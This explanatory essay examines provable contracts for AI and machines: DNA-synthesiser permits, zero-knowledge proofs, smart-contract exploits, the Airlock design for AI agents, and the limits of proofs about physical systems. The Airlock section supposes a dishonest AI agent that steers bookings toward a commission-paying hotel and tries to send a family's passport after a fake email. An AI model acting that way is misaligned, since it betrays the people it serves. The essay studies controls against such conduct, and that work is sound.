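A chip that runs only approved software can still send a harmful command to a drone or a laboratory machine. Provable contracts are supposed to stop such commands before the machine carries them out. The closest technology in wide use is the smart contract, which the blockchain Ethereum has run since 2015.

### From blockchains to machines

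A blockchain is a record of transactions, and thousands of computers keep identical copies of it. A smart contract is a program stored in that record that can hold money and pay it out. For example, two people could each pay $100 into a contract that gives all $200 to whoever correctly predicted a football result. Every computer in the network runs the program, and they all get the same answer because they start from the same state and process the same transactions in the same order (*Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, 2026). Neither person can back out, and they don't need a bank or a court to enforce the bet.

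A smart contract can change only the blockchain's own records. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to drones, robots, chip factories and chemical synthesis by putting the program in secure hardware that controls the machine. Moving the contract off the blockchain removes one of its main protections. Tampering with one computer on Ethereum doesn't change the result, because thousands of others still compute the right answer. A contract inside a machine may run on a single chip in a building the attacker owns.

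### One request to a DNA synthesiser

Tegmark and Omohundro list DNA synthesisers among the devices that need provable contracts but don't describe a request in detail, so the steps below are one plausible design. In this example, a synthesiser may make a molecule only if it contains nothing on a health agency's list of forbidden sequences and a biosafety committee has approved the project. The design doesn't address whether the list is adequate.

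1. The agency signs the current list. The committee signs a permit that names the laboratory, the amount of DNA it may order and an expiry date.
2. A biologist wants a gene of 900 letters. The laboratory's software writes a request with the sequence, the permit and a serial number. It attaches a proof that no part of the sequence matches the list, and signs everything with the laboratory's key.
3. The contract chip checks all three signatures, the expiry date, the amount left on the permit and the serial number, which stops anyone from sending an old request again. It then writes out the statement "this sequence contains nothing on the current list" for itself, and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that.
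4. If everything is in order, the chip unlocks the pumps for this one sequence, deducts 900 letters from the permit and adds a signed entry to a log.
5. If any check fails, the pumps stay locked. The chip returns the reason, so that the laboratory can renew an expired permit or download a newer list.
6. If the chip detects tampering, it erases its keys. The pumps obey only commands signed with those keys, so the machine stops working instead of working unchecked.

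The proof adds very little here, because the chip could easily compare 900 letters with the list itself and most of the protection comes from the signatures. A proof is more useful when compliance with a rule is hard to establish but a proof of it is easy to check. An example is a rule that a new control program must never overheat a sample, whatever order its steps finish in. The first provable contracts would therefore probably be ordinary permission checks in very secure hardware, which would still be a big improvement on a machine that makes whatever its owner types in.

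### Keeping the sequence secret

A drug company may be willing to follow the rule but not to show an inspector its unreleased products. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. The friend is convinced without learning what colour either ball is.

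The synthesiser itself has to know the sequence in order to make it, so the proof can hide the sequence only from other people, such as an inspector who reads the log. Let *w* be the sequence written as a number, and let *H* be a fingerprint of it, computed as *h*(*w*, *r*), where *r* is a random number that the company keeps secret. The log contains only *H*. Suppose there are just three approved sequences, numbered 17, 29 and 40. In the method that turns rules into polynomials, the company has to prove that it knows a *w* and an *r* for which

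(*h*(*w*, *r*) − *H*)² + (*w* − 17)²(*w* − 29)²(*w* − 40)² = 0

Neither part can be negative, so both must be zero. This means the fingerprint belongs to *w*, and *w* is on the list. Without the random number, the inspector could compute the fingerprints of all three approved sequences and see which one matched. The inspector still has to trust the chip to make the molecule that matches the fingerprint.

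Gabbay proposes a standard format for such certificates. Each one includes the proof and identifies the rule, the version of the software that translated the rule into a polynomial, the proposed action, the public data and the approved settings of the proof system. For longer calculations, the hidden data must include the intermediate steps. In one example, a table of powers showing that 2² = 4 must also contain 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, and each entry must point to the one it builds on. A table with only 2² = 4 fails, even though that entry is true.

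This design still has no working implementation or measurements of how long the proofs take to produce. It assumes that the translation software has no bugs, that somebody trustworthy manages the settings, and that the cryptography is sound.

### Networks of contracts and rules for changing the rules

A contract that checks only its own machine's orders can't detect when someone splits a suspicious order among several laboratories. Contracts on different machines could share their logs to catch this. They could also monitor one another. For example, a laboratory's synthesiser, freezer and door lock might each send a signed message every minute. If one stopped sending messages or reported tampering, the others would lock and alert the staff.

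Tegmark and Omohundro draw inspiration from John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each of three devices makes a mistake 1% of the time, independently of the others, a majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Failures caused by attacks are rarely independent, though, since a flaw in one chip is also in every other chip of the same model. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want networks with proven resistance to deliberate attacks. A result of this kind, from 1980, shows that devices exchanging unsigned messages can reliably reach agreement only if fewer than a third of them are faulty or send false messages. A network of ten can tolerate three such devices. But if all ten run the same software, an attacker who can corrupt three can probably corrupt the rest.

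The rules also have to change as biologists discover new dangers and correct old mistakes. A meta-contract says how. For instance, seven national agencies might each hold a key, with these rules:

- Adding a sequence to the forbidden list takes two signatures.
- Removing one takes six signatures and a public notice 30 days in advance.

A thief with two stolen keys could then delay legitimate research but couldn't make the machines produce anything dangerous that they couldn't already produce. However, any two agencies could keep a mistaken entry on the list forever by refusing to sign.

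A meta-contract can also forbid some changes no matter how people vote. Dickerson, Gazzillo and colleagues proposed this for blockchains in *Proof-Carrying Smart Contracts* (2018). Programmers could replace a contract's code to fix bugs, but the network would accept the new code only with a proof that it still met a fixed specification. For the synthesisers, the specification might be that no machine ever makes smallpox DNA. Even seven signatures couldn't change that rule or correct a mistake in it. Fixing a mistake would require somebody to have the power to change the specification, and that person would control everything governed by it.

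A voting rule can require several keys to approve an action, but the owners of the keys may not be independent. In 2022 hackers stole more than $500 million from Ronin, a service that moved cryptocurrency between blockchains. Withdrawals needed five of nine keys. One company held four of them, and an old permission that nobody had cancelled let it use a fifth, so breaking into that company was enough to satisfy the rule. Tegmark and Omohundro have a similar worry on a larger scale, conceding that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures its national government.

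### Whether contracts can remove social dilemmas

Tegmark and Omohundro also think that networks of contracts could "completely eliminate social dilemmas", situations in which everyone does what is best for themselves and ends up worse off. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, can each test a new system carefully or rush it out. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
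|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever company B does, company A gets 1 more by rushing than by being careful, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

Now suppose they can sign a contract that their hardware enforces. Once both have signed, neither can release a system that hasn't passed the tests. If only one signs, the contract has no effect and both are free to rush.

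| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A refuses** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Signing never makes a company worse off, and each company gains 1 if both sign. The contract works because it binds both companies or neither. If A's signature bound A alone, B could rush and leave A with a payoff of 1.

Another way is to make each company pay for the harm it does to the other, which is closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro describe. In the first table, rushing always lowers the other company's payoff by 2. Suppose the contract charged 2 for rushing. If B were careful, A would get 2 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushed, A would get 0 by rushing and 1 by being careful. A would therefore do better by being careful in both cases, provided that somebody had worked out the right charge.

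Contracts can solve this dilemma only if the hardware can detect whether a company is rushing. A company with a secret data centre could sign and rush anyway. Everyone who matters also has to take part, because a third company that stays out can rush while its rivals are careful. But if the contract takes effect only once everyone has signed, any company can block it by refusing to sign.

The companies must also want high payoffs for their own sake. If each cares only about its lead over the other, every cell in the second table is worth zero to both, and neither has a reason to sign. There may also be several possible agreements, some better for A and some better for B, and the companies must choose one before a contract can enforce it.

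Even a contract that works perfectly may harm people outside it. If "is careful" is read as "keeps prices high" and "rushes" as "cuts prices", the first table describes two shops that would like to form a cartel. Cartels often collapse because members cheat, and a provable contract would stop them from cheating. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a proposal for binding AI agents to agreements, therefore suggests that certain contracts might need special approval or disclosure. "Completely eliminate" is thus far too strong. Contracts could remove the dilemmas in which mistrust is the only obstacle, but somebody would still have to decide which agreements to allow.

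### Contracts that act on false or misleading reports

The football bet depends on somebody telling the contract who won. Blockchain programmers call a service that reports outside facts an *oracle*. If the oracle reports the wrong winner, the contract automatically pays the wrong person, even if the report is signed.

Machines have the same problem with their sensors. A contract might open a laboratory door only when the air pressure inside is lower than outside, so that germs can't drift out. If somebody blocks the sensor's tube, the contract will open the door based on an old reading. Tegmark and Omohundro want a formal way to calculate how far to trust a combination of sensors.

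Comparing readings catches a broken or hacked sensor, but it doesn't help when an attacker changes the thing being measured. In October 2022 a trader did this to Mango Markets, a lending service run by smart contracts. He bought enough of a little-traded token to push its price up more than tenfold, then borrowed about $110 million against the tokens he held. The oracles had reported the price correctly, but the contracts wrongly used it as a measure of what the tokens were worth.

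### Contracts that did exactly what their code said

Smart contracts have also lost a great deal of money without any false reports. In 2016 thousands of people invested in the DAO, a fund on Ethereum that had no managers. When an investor withdrew money, the contract sent the payment before reducing the investor's balance. An attacker wrote a program that responded to each payment by immediately asking for another. Someone with a balance of $100 could receive $100, ask again while the balance was still $100, and repeat this many times. The attacker took about $50 million in cryptocurrency.

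Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to return the money by rewriting the record, which a blockchain is supposed to prevent. The following year, someone accidentally took control of a program that many digital wallets shared and deleted it, permanently freezing well over $100 million. Ethereum's users did not intervene.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* notes that serious exploits remain common, even though projects hire security firms and hold contests to find flaws before launch. AI systems can now find many of these flaws. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, collected 541 real attacks and tested AI agents on copies of the blockchains as they stood at the time. The best scores were 37.5% for detecting the flaw, 43.7% for exploiting it and 23.4% for repairing it. On 200 of the cases, the top agent, which used GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million in simulated profit at a cost of $2.39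 per case, or less than $500 in total.

The agents' training data may have helped them, since people had already carried out all of these attacks and written about many of them. But GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models. The agents were also better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them, which is worrying because a contract's owner has to repair a flaw correctly before an attacker exploits it.

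These losses are partly an argument for provable contracts. Most smart contracts have no proof of correctness, and trying to prove that nobody can withdraw more than their balance would have exposed the DAO's mistake before anyone invested. That proof would not have prevented the loss at Mango Markets, where the borrower stayed within the limits that the contracts set. The DAO's investors got their money back only because Ethereum's users could rewrite a record, but nobody can undo the release of a virus from a laboratory.

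### Signatures rest on unproved assumptions

Even a contract with a perfect specification needs a way to verify where its instructions come from. The synthesiser uses digital signatures to check that the list came from the agency and the permit from the committee. Forging a signature should be impossible in practice, but the security proofs for signatures, like most in cryptography, rest on the unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. A proof without any such assumption would also prove P ≠ NP, the famous conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check.

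AI systems have started to challenge these assumptions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also reports a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither attack affected any system in use.

An attack like the one on HAWK is easy to confirm. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the researchers can send their code to anyone, who can watch it recover keys and forge signatures on a weaker version of the scheme within hours. A modest speed-up like the one for AES is harder to confirm, and even with a Lean proof, an expert needs to check that the theorem states the right claim.

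In a more serious announcement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that tests of their unreleased models had separately led both companies to mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, these weaknesses have always been there and a software update to the same method can't remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

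The announcement casts doubt on any contract that relies on the affected algorithms. It is unclear from the statement whether these include signature schemes. If they do, a capable enough attacker could sign a false permit or approve a new rule, and the contract would treat it as valid. Zero-knowledge proofs could be at risk too. Halo2, one of the systems Gabbay suggests using, relies on elliptic curves, so anyone who could break those curves could produce valid-looking certificates for false claims.

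The findings do not affect ordinary formal proofs or the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. A Lean proof contains every step of the argument, so checking it involves no secret keys and no assumption about what an attacker can compute. But a provable contract needs secure signatures as well as a formal proof. Even a flawless proof that the synthesiser obeys its committee gives little protection if somebody else can sign as the committee.

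Designers can prepare for such discoveries by requiring two signatures from schemes based on unrelated mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. They also need a safe way to replace a scheme that fails. This is difficult for a chip with a public key fixed in its circuits at the factory, because the update that replaces the old scheme must carry a signature the chip already accepts.

### Proof-carrying contracts for AI agents

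The most complete design so far is for AI agents that book hotels and make payments. Ciliberto and colleagues run the agent inside a program they call the Airlock, which holds the money, passwords and documents the agent needs. The agent can act on the outside world only by asking the Airlock to use a tool, and must attach a Lean proof to every request.

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment:

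- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The family's passport goes only to the right consulate.
- Every hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock also holds the agency's 300-euro fee and pays it when the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

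In the example, a somewhat dishonest agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no proof exists and the Airlock rejects the request. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the Airlock keeps the first answer. Later, a fake email asks the agent to send the passport to a different address, and its attempt to do so also fails. The Airlock can block these requests without recognising that the commission is a bribe or that the email is fake.

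Each tool comes with a model, a description of everything that might happen while it runs. The agent has to prove that every outcome in the model satisfies the clauses. Suppose it has already committed 900 euros and wants a room that will cost at most 600. Under the model, the total could be anything from 900 to 1,500, which is within the budget. A third room with the same limit could bring the total to 2,100, so the Airlock would refuse it, even if the hotel would have charged only 450. The agent must also prove that the model allows at least one outcome, because a model that allowed none would make any request count as safe.

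The world may change while the agent looks for a proof, so the proof must stay valid for a set number of further steps. Between requests, the Airlock takes its own steps, such as refunding the family when the deadline is close.

This differs from an ordinary list of permissions because the family states only what must remain true and doesn't have to work out in advance which payments are safe in which order. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one, as long as seven assumptions are true.

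| Assumption | Example of how it could fail |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug like those in Lean's checker |
| The models cover everything the tools might do | A hotel adds a fee that the model leaves out |
| The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own steps keep it there | A refund takes too long and misses the deadline |
| The Airlock runs as designed | Its host secretly changes the software |
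| The Airlock's records match the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records still show as booked |
| The clauses capture what the parties want | The flight and the hotel are for different dates |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | Somebody leaves a network connection open |

The main attraction of the design is that none of its assumptions requires the agent to be well behaved, which fits Tegmark and Omohundro's plan closely. Some of the assumptions are within the designers' control. For example, the Airlock records each payment instruction before sending it. If the connection then fails, the records may include a payment that never happened, but they will never omit one that did. Designers can also word the records more modestly, as "the hotel confirmed the booking on Tuesday" rather than "we have a room", so that they remain true after a cancellation.

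The assumption that the Airlock runs as designed looks weaker. Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host an Airlock, because both parties can use attestation to check which software it is running, and they cite AMD's technology as an example. But the TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from Intel machines, which would let a dishonest host convince both parties that they were using a genuine Airlock while it ran different software. On AMD machines, the attack recovered secret signing keys from software inside the protected area, so a host could probably steal the Airlock's keys too. For now, an Airlock's security therefore depends on who owns the computer it runs on.

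The hotel ratings have a different weakness. They come from an AI model that both parties choose when they sign, and its ratings count as true. A hotel could write its description to get a higher rating, and every proof that relied on that rating would still be valid.

Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their definitions and theorems in Lean, but they have not tested how well the system works in practice. They propose measuring whether agents can find the proofs in time, whether they finish useful tasks and how much this costs. They would also count rejected requests, so that a system that refuses everything doesn't look successful. The design covers only one agent under one contract, which is far from the networks that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind.

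## What a proof can say about the physical world

The Airlock's proofs are about its own records, so they protect the family only if those records are accurate. All proofs about machines have this limitation because they start from a mathematical model, such as a formula for how quickly a car slows down. A real machine that behaves differently from the model may do what the proof seemed to rule out.

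Experts with a strong theory can still get a model badly wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it fed the reaction. If they had proved from their model that the explosion couldn't exceed 8 million tons, a sound checker would have accepted the proof.

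### Missing laws and missing data

In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs work on symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs. Nobody proved that the rover would land safely, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the software.

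By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. These figures combine decades of very different spacecraft, but verified software would still leave most of the risk.

Even with the right physical laws, a prediction needs data about the system's starting state. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1,400 terabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain in the same detail would take 1.4 billion terabytes, and people would have to correct errors in the map by hand.

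Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models and measurements, and that has held up well so far. The huge AI-written proofs of 2026 are about mathematics and software, where people wrote the rules themselves. Proofs about the physical world also depend on measurements, such as how slippery a road is, which faster proving doesn't provide.

### From a property to reality

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing library Hypothesis, distinguishes between the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. For a factory robot, the property might be that it never hits anyone. The specification might require the arm to stop within 0.2 seconds when somebody breaks a light beam, and the implementation is the code that does this. In reality, somebody may reach over the beam without breaking it,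 so the arm may hit them even if the code meets the specification.

A proof shows that an implementation meets its specification. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post by a supporter of formal methods, agrees that a proof gives no assurance that the specification matches the physical world.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* tries to connect proofs to the physical world by adding an explicit model of it. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the model is accurate. He would rather people did threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. But a list of threats can also leave something out, and an explicit model at least gives critics definite assumptions to attack, as explicit definitions did in cryptography.

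His objection about neural networks is harder to answer. They are far too large for verification tools, and they run on rounded numbers, so a proof that treats the numbers as exact may not apply to the real program. This can matter in practice. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT took image classifiers that a verifier had certified as safe against small changes to certain pictures, and used rounding errors to find small changes that made the classifiers mislabel those pictures.

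Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people could avoid the problem by building verified tools instead of AI agents. A user can ask a tool for the best next action, carry it out and ask again. A few lines of code can automate this, and a proof about the tool doesn't cover that code. He still wants formal verification used as one method among several.

Some harms are hard to rule out because they happen in someone else's system. A commenter on Dickson's critique pointed out that a program can carry a proof that it never drives two motors in opposite directions. But proving that the program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server would require a model of that server, including the bug.

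### Whether such proofs are impossible in principle

*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* argues that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the world works. The page is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence. The page gives the example of Rowhammer, in which a program changes a memory cell that it provably never writes to. It also cites Einstein's remark that the laws of mathematics are not certain as far as they refer to reality.

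*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve for 11 months, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers knew all the relevant physics and had tested the probe on the ground, but none of their tests reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

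Yudkowsky also describes the loss of the Viking 1 lander, which a proof might have helped prevent. In 1982 engineers sent the lander an update to protect its battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. The requirement that the update leave the antenna software unchanged is easy to specify, and proving it requires no model of Mars.

A commenter replied to Yudkowsky that proofs about AI could work as they do in cryptography, where a proof rests on stated assumptions, experiments test them, and the proof establishes much of the rest. This seems right. The argument from principle shows that no proof can make people certain about the world, but no bridge or aircraft meets that standard either. The argument does weaken the guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro promise.

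### Bounds instead of exact predictions

Omohundro answered many of these objections in forum discussions in 2024. His most useful reply is that a proof only has to show that a system's behaviour stays within safe limits, not predict exactly what the system will do. For example, an engineer can use the lowest strength that the wood might have to show that a shelf will hold 50 kilograms, without simulating its atoms.

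Every claim also depends on a model of what an attacker can do. Engineers have good formulas for how steel beams bend, but an attacker who interferes with the steelworks can produce beams that don't follow the formulas. Omohundro therefore wants formal models of each branch of engineering to include the ways someone could undermine their assumptions. For the most important systems, the model would allow the attacker to do anything the laws of physics permit.

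Omohundro addresses the concern about missing laws by citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known fundamental physics already covers everything in ordinary life. A critic replied that engineers use separate approximations for friction, fluids and semiconductors rather than starting from fundamental physics, and take many of the numbers from experiments. A person who knew only the fundamental theory would have no idea how water freezes under high pressure. Both claims can be true, but a proof about a real bridge will depend on the measured strength of steel.

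Omohundro pointed out that the world has about five million bridges and that they rarely fail, because engineers have good design rules. If someone wrote those rules in Lean, anyone could check a proof that a design follows them without trusting the engineer. A critic replied that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. The critic was confident they could design a bridge that followed every rule and still collapsed.

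Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries and said that much higher standards would be necessary. Like the laboratory rules, the practices would have to work even when the designer is looking for gaps in them.

Anyone trying to prove a physical system safe would have to choose how detailed the model should be. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and knocked down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six people. Omohundro gave this as an example of the flaws that guaranteed designs should prevent. A critic answered that a proof from the ship's circuit diagram would be trivial, because power supplies in circuit diagrams don't fail, while a proof from basic physics would be impossible. In November 2025 US investigators traced the first blackout to a signal wire that a label had kept from going fully into its terminal, a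 fault that a circuit diagram wouldn't show.

Omohundro responded that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but they can limit how likely failures are and how much damage they do. For example, a ship could have an anchor that drops automatically when its systems fail. A proof about the anchor still needs assumptions, but not a list of everything that could cut the ship's power.

### A car that can always stop

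A proof about a moving machine has to cover its software and its motion together. The software makes decisions at separate moments, while the machine moves continuously. The computer scientist André Platzer developed a logic for such systems whose formulas can contain both program steps and equations for how quickly things change. KeYmaera X, a program from Platzer's group, checks proofs in this logic with a core of about 1,700 lines of code.

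Suppose a car is *d* metres from a wall and travelling at *v* metres per second, and its brakes slow it by *b* metres per second every second. It takes *v*/*b* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/(2*b*) metres. It can stop in time if:

*v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*

At 20 metres per second, with *b* = 5, the car needs 40 metres.

The proof that braking works uses an invariant, much like the proof about the loop that added up an array. The condition is the same as 2*bd* − *v*² ≥ 0. During a very short time *t*, the distance shrinks by *vt*, so 2*bd* falls by 2*bvt*. The speed falls by *bt*, so *v*² also falls by about 2*bvt*. These changes cancel, so 2*bd* − *v*² stays the same until the car stops. Then *v* is zero and 2*bd* is still not negative, so the car has not gone through the wall.

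The software complicates this because it doesn't check the condition continuously. Suppose it decides every half second whether to brake or to accelerate by 2 metres per second every second. If the wall is 45 metres away, the car could brake and stop with 5 metres to spare. But if it accelerates for half a second instead, it will be travelling at 21 metres per second with 34.75 metres left, and it will need 44.1 metres to stop.

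The software therefore has to look ahead before it accelerates. If *T* is the time between decisions and *A* is the acceleration, the rule is:

*d* ≥ *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next decision, and the last is the distance it will then need to stop. In the example they add up to 54.35 metres. The proof covers every sequence of decisions, as long as the car could stop in time at the start and the software brakes whenever the rule forbids acceleration.

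Omohundro's bounds are easy to include in this proof. Suppose the speedometer may be wrong by 0.5 metres per second and the distance sensor by 1 metre, and the brakes may achieve only *b* = 3 metres per second squared on a wet road. The car then needs 20.5²/(2 × 3) + 1, or about 71 metres, just to be able to stop, instead of 40. This calculation doesn't require simulating the tyres, but the car has to keep the larger distance on dry roads too, and the proof doesn't apply to a road where the brakes do worse than 3.

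Software can also monitor the assumptions during the drive. If the car brakes and slows less than the model predicts, the monitor can detect this almost immediately, but by then the car may already be too close to the wall to stop in time.

### Aircraft, drones and self-driving cars

The best real example is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. When two aircraft get too close, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. Its advice comes from a huge table that its developers computed by optimisation, so nobody can judge the system's safety by reading the table.

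In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues worked out the conditions under which each kind of advice is safe. They proved that, if those conditions hold and the pilot follows the advice, the aircraft never comes within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other one. The proof also gave them a very thorough way to look for mistakes in the system, which engineers had already tested heavily. When they compared its table with the conditions, they found situations in which its advice did not meet the conditions.

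The main model assumes that the other aircraft keeps the same course and rate of climb, and that the pilot responds within a set time. Suppose two aircraft at the same height will meet in 25 seconds. If one pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then climbs at 25 feet per second, the aircraft will pass about 500 feet apart. If the other pilot starts the same climb at the same moment, the aircraft will collide.

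A proof about the system's advice doesn't cover whether pilots follow it. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, an earlier system advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the planes collided, killing 71 people.

Engineers later replaced the table with 45 neural networks in a version of the collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons, which is tiny compared with a language model. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks and found an input for which one network violated another property. In 2024 Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and Platzer combined proofs about a network with proofs about motion. For similar collision-avoidance networks, they proved that some kinds of encounter stay safe forever and identified where the networks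 fail in others.

Proofs have also helped to protect drones from hackers. A programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, rebuilt the computers of a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot, using seL4 to separate the flight controls from less important software. In tests, hackers given access to part of the computer couldn't reach the flight controls. The proofs covered the separation between programs, but not physical hazards such as wind or a failing rotor.

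The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* from ARIA, a British government research agency, lists the control of physical machines among the areas where the agency wants to demonstrate new verification tools. Omohundro expects that makers of self-driving cars will have to supply machine-checkable safety certificates before society trusts their vehicles.

A certificate for the braking rule looks feasible now. But the rule needs the distance *d*, which a self-driving car usually gets with the help of neural networks that interpret images and other sensor data. If the networks miss a pedestrian, the software may use the distance to the next car, and the braking proof will still be valid. Such perception errors are probably the biggest obstacle to a certificate for the whole car, because nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

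### The bet on an unpickable lock

A mechanical lock avoids most of these difficulties. It has few parts, its physics is well understood, and it doesn't need to recognise objects such as pedestrians. In 2024 Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro included designing a provably unpickable lock in a list of suggested projects for the field. Hatfield-Dodds called the idea "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that it would fail.

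An ordinary door lock contains a row of spring-loaded pins, and the right key lifts each to the right height. With six pins and ten possible heights, there are a million possible keys. But the parts never fit perfectly, so one pin usually jams before the others. A lock picker can feel when that pin reaches the right height and then move on to the next, so opening the lock takes at most about 60 tries. Omohundro would physically separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing within the attacker's reach gives any information about the correct key.

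People immediately disagreed about what counts as picking. One commenter asked about an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its own shape. Another joked about a robot arm that takes the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. A third thought that finding the right definition was a large part of the challenge, and that an arbiter should judge it later.

Goldhaber accepted the bet, and they agreed on these terms:

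- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has formally verified that a lock design can't be mechanically picked, and has made at least three consistent copies.
- If such a lock exists, Goldhaber wins if credible attempts by experts have failed by the end of 2027. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- The lock must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and the lock pickers may study the design beforehand.
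- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or no credible attempts take place, each of them gives half his stake to charity.

A lock with the minimum of a thousand possible keys would also need some way to limit the number of tries, because someone who tried one every ten seconds would get through them all in under three hours.

Goldhaber staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000, so he needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even. He later put his chances below 10%, because he had expected a relevant project to start within six months and none had.

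In May 2026, Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) covered the defeat of a lock that its maker had presented as unpickable. The defeat is weak evidence about verified locks, since this one apparently had no formal proof. The readers' comments are more relevant. One comment was that any lock must react slightly differently to different keys, so sensitive enough equipment could always reveal the right one. Another was that unpickable locks do exist if the attacker's effort is limited. A proof would have to specify that limit, including how precisely the attacker can listen to the lock and feel it move.

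No verified lock seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Less than four weeks remain to prove a design and make three copies, so Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win the bet. He had predicted that either nobody would attempt the project or it would fail. Apparently nobody has attempted it, so the result will not show whether such a lock is possible. AI became far better at writing proofs during those two years, so a lack of proving ability probably did not hold the project back. Somebody still has to model the pins, the springs and the lock picker's tools, and then build the lock.

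## Requiring proofs everywhere

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, processors would refuse to run unproven code, but this wouldn't stop anyone who could get a processor that accepts it. The plan can therefore guarantee safety worldwide only if unchecked hardware is rare or can't do much harm.

### The proposed mandate

Tegmark and Omohundro propose a worldwide standard modelled on drug approval. Just as an American company has to satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before selling it, developers would have to show that a potentially harmful AI system meets safety standards before deploying it. Society would agree on the standards, and machines would enforce them. Every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that the hardware will not run code without a proof of compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this requirement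 to draw money into safety research, as the FDA's rules draw money into clinical trials. They cite an estimate that the world would spend less than $150 million on AI safety in 2023, compared with $63 billion on cosmetic surgery.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark made a weaker demand. He said AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without any figures on how many patients will suffer bad side effects.

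The drug comparison fits this weaker demand better, because the FDA doesn't require mathematical proofs. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a particular reaction, the company can be about 95% confident that the reaction affects fewer than one person in 1,000. Tegmark and Omohundro consider testing a sample insufficient against an attacker, but it works for drugs because no attacker is searching for the cases that the trial missed. Evasion also matters more for AI, because one unapproved system might endanger everyone, while a smuggled drug mainly endangers the people who take it.

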